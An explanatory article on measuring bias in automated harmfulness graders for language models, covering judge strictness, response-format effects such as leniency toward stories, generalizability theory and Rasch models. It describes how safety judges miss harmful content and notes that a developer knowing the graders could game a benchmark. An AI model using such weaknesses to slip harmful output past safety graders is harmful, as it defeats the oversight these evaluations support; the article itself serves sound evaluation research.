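# Rater severity and response-format bias in automated harmfulness grading

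## What automated harmfulness graders do and how they can be biased

In automated harmfulness grading, one AI system decides whether another's output is harmful. A researcher sends dangerous or borderline requests to a language model (the target model) and passes each response to a judge. The judge is a second language model or a trained classifier, and it returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Safety testing requires grading more responses than human readers could handle. Researchers total the verdicts to produce published safety scores. For example, OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card, the safety document released with the model, that grading models of this kind produce its "not_unsafe" figures.

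Such a score depends on the judge as well as on the target model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing its results directly with most scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. Human exam markers have similar biases. Some mark harder than others regardless of the script, which psychometricians call rater severity, and some give better marks for neat handwriting. In the same way, an automated judge may flag too much or too little across all responses, or its verdict may change when a response is written as a story instead of a list.

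### One grading step

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how verdicts can differ with a case in which an attacker asks a model for fake news. The model answers with an absurd headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and adds that the story is false. To have a general-purpose language model judge this response, a program can paste it and the request into a grading prompt, which tells the judge what to look for. One grading prompt in the comparison asks whether the response is an instance of the requested behaviour and adds rules, such as not counting vague or very short instances. The judge replies "Yes" or "No" with an explanation, and the program keeps the yes or no. Another grading prompt leaves out the request and asks the same judge model only how harmful the text is on a scale from 1 to 5.

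*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this step. A judge J takes a response R and a request P and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack and 0 if it does not. An ideal criterion s takes the same inputs and returns the correct 1 or 0 under a given study's definition of harm. Researchers usually can't observe s, so they use human labels in its place. They run J to learn about s, and the judge's bias is the systematic part of the difference between J and s.

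Many judges return something other than a yes or no. Calculating a rate of harmful responses from ordinal scores requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff can affect the rate as much as the choice of judge. On one set of 1-to-5 scores, Wan and colleagues counted 4.6% of responses as harmful with a cutoff of 3, and 1.3% when only the top score counted. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives practical help. In most hazard categories, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation, so a response that condemns a crime but explains how to commit it still counts.

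Pairwise judges compare two responses to the same request and choose the safer one or declare a tie. This produces a win rate for one model over another, which doesn't measure how many responses were harmful. If a judge sees every response as slightly more harmful, the effect should mostly cancel out. But a judge's preference for one response format will bias the win rate if one model uses that format more.

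### Kinds of judge

The crudest judge is a list of phrases. It counts any response containing a listed phrase as a refusal and every other response as a successful attack. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 phrases, including "I cannot" and "unethical" but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". Working instructions that include the word "never" are therefore graded as safe, while the pizza headline is graded as a successful attack. This list produced far more false alarms than misses, whereas a substring detector in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a target model generates could change results from substring matching by up to 30%, perhaps because a longer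 response is more likely to contain a listed phrase.

Trained classifiers replace the list with a model fitted to labelled examples. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced Meta's family of these classifiers. Llama Guard 3, a later release, receives the request and the response and labels the response safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, checks whether the response contains an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues also proposed testing any such classifier before relying on it, using responses that refuse and then comply anyway, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text on an unrelated subject. Many classifiers in use at the time did badly on these tests.

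A classifier's training determines what it checks for. OpenAI's Moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed were answers to requests for misinformation. The tool also receives the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Unlike classifiers, prompted general models get their definition of harm from the grading prompt. They were nearly as common as classifiers in the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. A researcher can change the definition by editing a sentence, but the prompt's wording then becomes another source of variation in the grades. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that these models also tend to overrate empty compliance, such as a response that promises a step-by-step guide but doesn't provide one.

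Some safety benchmarks, such as *AILuminate* (2025) from the industry consortium MLCommons, combine the verdicts of fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models, partly so that no single grader can favour its own developer's systems. MLCommons keeps secret which graders it uses, because a developer who knew could use the same models to filter responses and earn a perfect score.

### Counting the errors

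Three rates describe how a judge performs on a set of responses. The false negative rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels safe. The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it labels harmful. The attack success rate, which is published most often, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the target model's response harmful. Because it requires no human labels, it is easy to publish but hard to interpret.

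Wan and colleagues used several judges to grade 1,040 responses from two models under one attack. One of the researchers had labelled every response by hand, finding 48 harmful and 992 safe, for an attack success rate of 4.6%. They acknowledge that one person's labels are a reference point, not ground truth. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Safe responses flagged (of 992) | False negative rate | False positive rate | Attack success rate |
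|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 43.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 72.9% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 33.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

The GPT-4o judge's attack success rate exactly matches the human rate, even though a third of the responses it flagged were safe, because its misses and false alarms happen to balance. A matching rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge is grading correctly, and the two rates may diverge as soon as the mix of responses changes.

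If p is the true share of harmful responses, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

attack success rate = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

When harm is rare, false positives make up a larger share of a grader's flags. Llama Guard 3 has a false positive rate of 2%, but 20 of its 65 flags are false positives.

The same identity shows that a judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold on another. Maple and colleagues tuned their ensemble of judges to avoid misses, which they regard as the more dangerous error. On 859 human-labelled responses, it had a false negative rate of 16.4% and a false positive rate of 37.9%. A judge with those rates should flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even one with nothing harmful in it. But in the benchmark itself, the ensemble flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks (requests rewritten to get past a model's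 safeguards). Safe responses must have triggered false alarms far more often in the labelled set than in the benchmark, so readers cannot apply the published error rates directly to the published scores.

### Strictness, discrimination and format

A strict judge calls more responses harmful than another judge or human labellers do on the same set, and a lenient judge calls fewer. In the table, Llama Guard 3 is strict, with 65 flags against the annotator's 48, and the HarmBench classifier is lenient, with 33. Being strict or lenient doesn't by itself mean a judge is wrong, because the graders being compared may use different definitions of harm.

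OpenAI Moderation is the awkward case. Its 58 flags make it look mildly strict, but only 13 of them landed on harmful responses. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, can tell strictness apart from poor discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to target models that refuse requests, and the arithmetic works equally well for judges. Let H be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags (one minus the false negative rate) and F the false positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

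d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discriminability, d′, is higher when the judge separates harmful from safe responses better. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the judge needs to flag a response, so a low value means a strict judge and a high value a lenient one. The counts in the table give the HarmBench classifier a d′ of 2.7 and OpenAI Moderation a d′ of 1.1, with almost identical criteria of about 1.2. Moderation's extra flags therefore come from poor discrimination rather than a lower criterion. Llama Guard 3 has both the highest d′ (3.6) and the lowest criterion (0.3). The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and 48 harmful responses leave wide margins of error, so small differences in these values mean little, though the gap between 2.7 and 1.1 is not small.

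A researcher can compensate for a judge's strictness by moving its cutoff or correcting its rate, but changing the cutoff will not fix a judge that cannot tell the two kinds of response apart.

A judge whose average strictness is sound can also be more lenient or stricter with some response formats. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in several styles. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 and its false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.14. This pattern indicates leniency, since a general loss of accuracy would have raised both rates. The classifier's false negative rate hardly changed when the responses were rewritten as bullet-point lists. Llama Guard 3 was slightly stricter on the stories, flagging three more of the 50 safe responses.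 An overall strictness figure for either judge would hide these differences, because the effect depends on both the judge and the format.

### When a format effect is a bias

A format effect is a bias when the verdict changes but the harmful content does not. Showing that the content is unchanged takes work, since rewriting a poison recipe as a short story could easily lose the quantities. Eiras and colleagues collected fresh human labels for the rewritten responses, without showing the earlier labels, and found agreement with the original labels of 0.99 or better in every style. This is good evidence that the rewrites preserved a yes-or-no verdict, but weaker evidence that they preserved an ordinal one, because a story could be somewhat less useful to a criminal than a list and still count as harmful.

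Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, avoid the problem with pairwise judging. They pair a response with a copy that has an added surface feature, such as an opening apology followed by the same harmful text, so the right answer is a tie. They report the net win rate of the altered copy, from −100% (the judge always prefers the original) to 100% (it always prefers the copy). GPT-4 Turbo scored 97% for the apology. A judge that fails to recognise ties but splits its choices evenly scores zero, and they count it as unbiased. Their measure therefore separates bias from noise. The same distinction applies to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which finds that judges give inconsistent verdicts on paraphrases and translations of one response. This inconsistency is format bias only if the verdicts tend to change in one direction.

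The line between form and content is harder to draw than either experiment suggests. The grading standard behind the MLCommons benchmark applies to the meaning of a response, "independent of its surface form", yet it gives a neutral narrative about a crime a lower legitimization score than an endorsement. The labelling rules of Wan and colleagues do not count clearly marked fiction as harmful when the request was for fake news, but they count steps for weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would not work. Adding "this story is false" can therefore change the label on a fake news response but not on weapons or hacking instructions. Anyone who claims that a grader has a format bias needs to state which definition of harm they are assuming.

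### Two ambiguous words

"Prompt" can mean the request sent to the target model or the grading prompt sent to the judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the prompts are requests reworded in several ways. Gupta and Tanwisuth vary the system prompt, which gives the target model standing instructions. Eiras and colleagues alter the response, but they call this "stylistic prompt formatting" and describe the result as prompt sensitivity. A finding that judges are "sensitive to prompts" could concern any of these, and it would not be evidence about the others.

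"Severity" is even more confusing, because its direction can reverse. Rasch models, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimate how severe each rater is and subtract that severity from the odds of a higher rating. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a higher rating means a better summary, so a severe rater is a strict one, as in ordinary speech. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply the same kind of model to hate speech, where a higher rating means a more hateful comment. Their severe raters have a higher bar for calling a comment hateful, which makes them lenient under the convention for harmfulness grading. "Leniency" can reverse too. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as the judge's total minus the reference total on a checklist of things a good answer should contain, so a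 lenient judge there says yes too often, which would make it strict if yes meant "harmful".

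## How generalizability theory splits the variance in ratings

When two verdicts on a response differ, the cause could be the judge, the grading prompt, the form of the response or chance. Classical test theory, the older approach to educational measurement, treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error term, which combines all of these causes. Generalizability theory splits the error by source. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a later book-length treatment. The calculations come from analysis of variance, but *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) explains that they are used to estimate the size of each source of variation, not to test for significance.

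### The model for one score

Suppose researchers take a set of harmful and harmless contents and write each one in every response format. Every judge then grades every version under every grading prompt, several times over. This is a fully crossed design. Let c stand for content, f for format, j for judge, g for grading prompt and e for variation between repeats. One score X is the overall mean μ plus an effect for each source and each combination of sources:

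X = μ + c + f + j + g + cf + cj + cg + fj + fg + jg + cfj + cfg + cjg + fjg + cfjg + e

The single letters are main effects. A judge's strictness, j, is how far the judge's average score lies above or below the overall mean. f and g measure the same difference for a format and a grading prompt, and c is how harmful a piece of content looks on average across all conditions.

The pairs are interactions, meaning whatever the main effects leave unexplained:

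- **cj:** judges disagree about which contents are harmful, beyond any difference in overall strictness.
- **cf:** a format changes the scores of some contents more than others.
- **cg:** a grading prompt raises some contents relative to others.
- **fj:** a format makes some judges stricter or more lenient than it makes others.
- **fg:** a grading prompt changes how judges in general treat a format.
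- **jg:** a wording makes some judges stricter than it makes others.

Longer combinations work the same way. For example, there would be an fjg effect if an instruction to ignore style changed how one judge treats stories but had no effect on another judge.

The theory assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance. The effects do not have to be normally distributed. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) estimated all 15 components of a four-way design for automated essay scoring, using 14,400 scores. That study could not separate the four-way interaction from random error, because doing so requires repeated scores for each combination of conditions and it had only one.

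Variance components don't show the direction of an effect. A large format component (f) shows that scores depend on format, but researchers have to compare the average scores for each format to learn whether judges are lenient toward stories. A small format component can hide shifts that differ between judges. The story rewrites by Eiras and colleagues made one judge more lenient and another slightly stricter, and opposite shifts like these partly cancel in f and show up in the format-by-judge component (fj).

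### What counts as signal

Researchers have to choose the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores are supposed to tell apart. If the object is content, the signal is σ²(c), the variance across contents of each content's average score over all acceptable formats, judges and grading prompts. Brennan calls that average the universe score. For a published safety score, the object is the target model.

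The choice of the object of measurement can affect reliability more than the data do. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, in which a model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 when the object was the combination of model and scaffold. It was lower for the model alone, from 0.148 to 0.841, because an advantage that depends on a particular scaffold then counted as error.

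Each facet is also either random or fixed. A facet is random if its conditions represent a larger set, such as all competent judges, and fixed if the researcher wants to draw conclusions only about the conditions in the study. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats grading prompts as random and judges as fixed, because researchers usually pick judges deliberately. This is reasonable for a team that will always use the same panel, but less so for published scores, which readers compare with scores from other judges. At least one facet must be random, because if all facets are fixed, the error is zero by definition.

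When a study never varies a facet, that facet's effects merge with the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* demonstrates this with one judge and one grading prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, which equals the generalizability coefficient when yes-or-no items are the only facet, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In simulations at the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed from one another moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, so a coefficient from such a design gives little information about the judge.

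### Relative and absolute error

Relative error affects comparisons between contents that judges grade under the same conditions. A strict judge raises every score equally, so its strictness cancels out and only the interactions with content remain:

σ²(δ) = σ²(cf)/n_f + σ²(cj)/n_j + σ²(cg)/n_g + … + σ²(e)/(n_f n_j n_g n_r)

Here n_f, n_j, n_g and n_r are the numbers of formats, judges, grading prompts and repeats in the average, and the dots stand for the longer interactions that include c. The rule, from Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992), is to divide each component by the number of conditions of every facet in its name.

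Absolute error is the difference between an observed score and its universe score. Its variance, σ²(Δ), contains everything in σ²(δ) plus the components that move all scores together, such as σ²(j)/n_j and σ²(fj)/(n_f n_j). Each kind of error has its own coefficient, running from 0 to 1:

Generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(δ)]

Dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(c) / [σ²(c) + σ²(Δ)]

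Ranking two target models with the same judge is a relative use of the ratings. Comparing an attack success rate with a fixed limit, or with a rate from a paper that used another judge, is an absolute use. Φ, the coefficient for absolute uses, can never be higher than Eρ², the coefficient for relative uses, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on which judge was used.

### An invented example

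The components below are invented to show the arithmetic and do not describe any real judges. All components missing from the table are zero.

| Component | Value | Enters relative error | Enters absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.10 | No (signal) | No (signal) |
| Judge | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Format | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| Grading prompt | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| Content-by-judge | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
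| Content-by-format | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Judge-by-format | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Judge-by-prompt | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Residual | 0.04 | Yes | Yes |

The total variance is 0.22, about what yes-or-no verdicts would produce if judges flagged a third of all responses. The square root of a variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret. A judge component of 0.02 means the judges' overall flag rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

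With one judge, one format, one grading prompt and no repeats, the relative error is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.07, so Eρ² = 0.10/0.17 = 0.59. The absolute error also includes 0.05 from the judge, format, grading prompt, judge-by-format and judge-by-prompt components, so Φ = 0.10/0.22 = 0.45.

Averaging the ratings of three judges divides the residual and every variance component that involves judges by three. The relative error falls to 0.0067 + 0.01 + 0.0133 = 0.03 and the absolute error to about 0.053. The corresponding coefficients rise to 0.77 and 0.65.

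The calculation needs no new verdicts, which is the practical appeal of the theory. In the first stage, the generalizability study, researchers estimate the components from a crossed sample. In the second, the decision study, they use those estimates to project how other designs would perform. Here are some projections from the invented components, with each content in one format:

| Design | Verdicts per response | Eρ² | Φ |
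|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 grading prompt | 1 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 1 judge, 3 grading prompts | 3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 judges, 1 grading prompt | 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 3 judges, 3 grading prompts | 9 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited judges, 1 grading prompt | – | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Three verdicts from different judges reduce error more than three verdicts from one judge using different grading prompts. Adding judges does not reduce the content-by-format component, however many are added, because they all see the content in the same format. An experimenter can rewrite the content in several formats and average the ratings, but an ordinary response comes in only one format.

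Treating the single judge as fixed raises the coefficients from 0.59 and 0.45 to 0.71 and 0.60 without changing any verdict. The increase occurs because the ways this judge rates particular content differently from other judges now count as signal. A coefficient is therefore hard to use if the report doesn't say whether the judge was treated as fixed or random.

Fewer scores can give higher reliability if they cover more tasks. Brennan's 2003 paper reanalyses a Californian science assessment in which students' relative performance varied a lot by task (0.493) and not at all by human rater (0.000). Φ was 0.70 with five tasks and three raters (15 scores per student), but 0.80 with ten tasks and one rater (10 scores per student).

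Rerunning a judge is often the least effective way to make its ratings more reliable. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated ratings of English learners' written requests by three language models under four grading prompts. Repeated runs of any one combination agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a common agreement measure. But Eρ² for a single rating was 0.74 once other models and grading prompts counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two grading prompts raised it to 0.88.

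### Why more test items cannot replace a second judge

Benchmark designers usually respond to noisy scores by adding test items. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out how far this can go when a language model does the grading. The object is now the system under test, s, and the facets are items, i, and judges, j. The relative error is

σ²(δ) = σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sij)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_i n_j n_r)

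With one judge and an ever larger number of items, every term shrinks toward zero except σ²(sj), which has no n_i under it. Reliability therefore levels off at

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]

If a harmfulness judge is lenient toward the polite caveats that one target model adds to its answers, it will be just as lenient on the ten-thousandth request as on the first. A larger benchmark therefore makes the judge's score for that model more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

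Brennan's module shows the same result in a small essay-marking example. With three essay topics and two raters, the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) was 0.74. The classical formula for doubling a test's length predicts 0.85 with six topics, but the correct projection is 0.82, because adding topics doesn't reduce the error from raters disagreeing about particular students.

The algebra implies a ceiling for any judge that interacts with the systems, but its height has to be measured. Anand collected about 350,000 scores from 0 to 5 for answer quality, not harm. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, the ceiling was 0.600 with a panel of nine judges that included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models it was 0.798, and on three other item sets those six gave ceilings between 0.829 and 0.929. Asking judges which of two answers was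 better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. None of these figures gives the ceiling for yes-or-no verdicts on harm.

The number of items still matters. On MT-Bench with the nine-judge panel, Anand projects that a reliability of 0.8 would take 25 judges at 30 items, mostly because there are so few items. Reliability of 0.8 allows an error variance of 0.011, a quarter of the system variance of 0.044, and the system-by-item term alone accounts for 0.286/30, or 0.0095. With unlimited items, the same components imply that three judges would be enough.

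Hardy and colleagues prove the equivalent result for agent benchmarks, with the scaffold in place of the judge. Adding an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by at most 0.097.

Averaging over more judges cannot remove a bias that all of them share. If every judge is lenient toward formal prose and one target model writes more formally than the rest, the resulting difference in scores is counted in σ²(s) and makes the benchmark look more reliable. Kishore built a shared preference for long answers into simulated ratings. The averaged ratings still correlated at 0.88 with human scores and had an Eρ² of 0.93. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. An analyst with real data would have to suspect a length bias before running that check.

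### Difficulties with harmfulness verdicts

The model adds effects together as if scores lay on a continuous scale, but most harmfulness verdicts are yes or no. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict depends on how often the answer is yes. At the 4.6% harm rate that Wan and colleagues found by hand labelling, the total variance is 0.044, so the invented content component of 0.10 would be impossible. Raw components from two sets of responses with different harm rates are therefore not comparable.

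In a linear model, a difference in strictness can also look like disagreement about particular content. Suppose a judge's log-odds of flagging any response are 1 higher than a colleague's. The judge then flags 73% of the time where the colleague flags 50%, but under 3% where the colleague flags 1%. Because the gap in percentage points varies with the content, a linear model finds a content-by-judge interaction, even though the gap in log-odds is constant. Hardy and colleagues avoid this by fitting the model to log-odds directly, and they warn that the linear version is especially misleading when nearly all outcomes are the same.

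Two checks suggest that using a linear model on binary data often distorts the results only modestly. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compared linear estimates for 15 language models answering test questions with estimates from a model designed for binary data, and the coefficients agreed to within 0.05 for 14 of the 15. Messing, who also applies the theory to safety verdicts from AILuminate, refitted results from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU on the log-odds scale. Differences between questions remained by far the largest component, but the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Both checks used right-or-wrong answers to test questions. Messing's models were right about 85% of the time, whereas the rate of harmful verdicts tends to be much closer to 0% or 100%. A linear analysis probably ranks the large components correctly, but its estimate of a small format or prompt component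 is less reliable.

Most studies use only a few judges or grading prompts, and a variance estimated from three or four of either is very uncertain. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated component for model strictness was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulated 200 studies, each with three phrasings of the scoring instruction. The estimated phrasing component averaged 0.177, close to its true value of 0.175, but its standard deviation was 0.183. The estimate from a single study of that size could easily be zero or twice the true value. Grading prompts are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten. Competent judges are harder to find, which is a practical reason to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to the judges used.

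Estimates of small variance components can be negative, although a true variance cannot. In a simple design that crosses contents with judges, the estimate for judges is the mean square for judges minus the mean square for the interaction, divided by the number of contents. If judges hardly differ, chance can make the interaction mean square larger than the one for judges. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* follows Brennan and sets negative estimates to zero. Anand does the same when reporting shares of variance but keeps the negative value in the error sum, which makes the error slightly smaller than zeroing would. Messing and Kishore use restricted maximum likelihood, a fitting method that avoids negative values. With any of these methods, an estimate of zero from three judges is weak evidence that judges are equally strict.

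The remaining difficulty is conceptual, because treating grading prompts as a random facet assumes that they are interchangeable ways of asking the same question. Messing requires them to share the same rubric, answer format, inserted content, scoring method and level of reasoning. Kishore proposes that two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent, but also warns against near-identical paraphrases, which hide variation that other researchers' wordings would introduce.

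One bad prompt can account for most of the variance. A fifth MMLU prompt in Messing's study left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model gave one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. In harmfulness grading, a prompt that changes what is being measured may be harder to spot. Wan and colleagues compared yes-or-no and 1-to-5 grading prompts that ask different questions, so judges should answer them differently. An analysis that pooled the two would count that difference as measurement error.

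## Many-facet Rasch models and what they show about ratings of harm

Many-facet Rasch models estimate how strict each judge is, whereas variance components describe only how much judges differ as a group. In Georg Rasch's original 1960 model, the chance of a correct answer on a test depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre extended the model to raters and other facets in 1989.

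The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, applies the model to a writing exam with 18 raters. Despite extensive training, their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread among the examinees. The two harshest raters agreed closely with each other, so a conventional reliability check would not have flagged them. One examinee marked by both received an average of 4.33, whereas the model predicts 4.84 from raters of average severity. Two harmfulness judges can also agree because they are similarly harsh.

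### The model for one verdict

Let P be the probability that a yes-or-no judge flags a response as harmful. The odds are P/(1 − P), and their natural logarithm is the log-odds, measured in logits. Zero logits means a 50% chance, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The Rasch model sets the log-odds equal to the harmfulness of the content minus the height of the judge's bar:

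log[P / (1 − P)] = θ_c − α_j

Here θ_c is the harmfulness of content c and α_j is the bar of judge j. A strict judge has a low bar. Response format and grading prompt can raise or lower the bar too, and a scale with more than two categories needs a threshold for each step up. If P(k) is the probability of category k, and higher categories are more harmful, the full model is

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ_c − α_j − φ_f − γ_g − τ_k

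where φ_f is the amount that format f adds to the bar, γ_g the amount that grading prompt g adds, and τ_k the threshold between categories k−1 and k.

The equation gives only the odds between neighbouring categories, but these can be chained together. Write x for θ_c − α_j − φ_f − γ_g. On a scale from 0 to 2, P(1) is e^(x−τ₁) times P(0), and P(2) is e^(x−τ₂) times P(1). Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

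P(0) = 1 / [1 + e^(x−τ₁) + e^(2x−τ₁−τ₂)]

and the other two follow. With only two categories, τ can be set to zero and the formula reduces to P = e^x / (1 + e^x).

This invented example uses yes-or-no verdicts and one grading prompt, whose effect is zero. The response has a harmfulness of 0.5 logits. A strict judge's bar is at −0.5 and a lenient judge's is at 1.0. Writing the response as a story raises both bars by 0.8.

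| Judge and format | Log-odds | Probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge, plain format | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Lenient judge, plain format | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Strict judge, story | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Lenient judge, story | −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 | 0.21 |

The story format multiplies both judges' odds by 0.45, but it lowers the strict judge's probability by 18 percentage points and the lenient judge's by 16. For a blatantly harmful response at 4 logits, the strict judge's probability would fall by only about one point, from 0.99 to 0.98. A format effect measured in percentage points therefore depends on how harmful the test responses are, and it is easiest to see with borderline responses.

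### Why the responses cancel out

The subtraction in the model has a useful consequence. Suppose both judges grade the same response and exactly one of them flags it. The odds that the strict judge (s) did so, and not the lenient one (l), are

[P_s (1 − P_l)] / [P_l (1 − P_s)] = e^(α_l − α_s)

The harmfulness of the response appears in both judges' log-odds, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as do the format and the grading prompt. In the example, the ratio of the judges' odds of flagging is e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the strict judge should be the one flagging in 82% of disagreements. That figure should be the same whether a benchmark is full of weapons instructions or mild insults. Rasch analysts call this property invariance. Raw flag rates lack it, because the gap between two judges' rates changes with the mix of responses.

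Invariance also gives a rough test for format bias that needs no special software. A researcher can count the disagreements between two judges separately for lists and for stories. If the strict judge gives the harsher rating in 82% of disagreements about lists but only half of those about stories, the difference in severity between the judges depends on the format, and the additive model is wrong.

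### Adding a judge-by-format term

One more term handles that case:

log[P(k) / P(k−1)] = θ_c − α_j − φ_f − κ_jf − γ_g − τ_k

The term κ_jf is the amount by which format f raises the bar of judge j beyond its average effect on all judges. Suppose that stories do not change the strict judge's bar and raise the lenient judge's by 1.6. The average format effect is still 0.8, with κ at −0.8 for the strict judge and 0.8 for the lenient one. The strict judge now flags the story with probability 0.73, the same as for the plain version, and the lenient judge with probability 0.11. A model without κ would estimate a moderate effect on both judges, although stories have no effect on the strict judge and a large one on the lenient judge. Eiras and colleagues found that two classifiers reacted in opposite ways to stories, which is a reason to include the term.

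*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses nearly the same structure for language models that choose between two answers. In its notation, the log-odds that judge j prefers answer A for item i under condition c are

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε

The term b_j is judge j's general lean toward answer A, δ_c is the shift that condition c causes in all judges, and κ_jc is judge j's departure from that shift. The slope a_j measures how strongly judge j responds to the panel's shared preference, q_i, and ε is noise. Because q_i comes from the panel rather than from human labels, it absorbs any bias all the judges share.

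### Linking judges and fixing the zero

Judges don't all have to grade the same responses, but some overlap must link them. Suppose judge A grades only responses from target model X, and judge B only responses from target model Y. Adding 1 logit to B's bar and 1 logit to the harmfulness of everything Y wrote leaves every probability unchanged, so more data of this kind can't tell us whether Y is safe or B is lenient. The ambiguity goes away if both judges grade a shared batch of responses, or if a third judge grades some responses from each target model.

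Formats also need to be linked, so at least some content has to appear in more than one format. If every story in a dataset answers a request about drugs and every list answers one about hacking, the effect of format cannot be separated from the harmfulness of the content. Ordinary benchmark data rarely provide this overlap.

The scale also needs a zero point, since only differences affect the probabilities. The Council of Europe guide sets the average rater's severity to zero, and an analyst can do the same with judges. Each judge's severity is then relative to the panel average, so the average judge gets a zero even if the whole panel is too lenient.

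Anchoring replaces that zero with one based on human ratings. The analyst first estimates the harmfulness of each item from human ratings, holds those values fixed, and then estimates only the judges' severity and thresholds. Without such a link, human and machine estimates are hard to compare. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits one Rasch model to human raters of summaries and another to language-model raters, so a severity of 0.5 in the first need not mean the same as 0.5 in the second. However, anchoring treats the human average as correct, so any bias that most human raters share will look like the opposite bias in the judges.

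### Fit statistics and threshold order

A Rasch analysis includes checks on whether each judge behaves as the model predicts. For a verdict x, which is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", the standardized residual is

z = (x − P) / √[P(1 − P)]

Two statistics summarize a judge's residuals:

outfit = average of z²

infit = sum of (x − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

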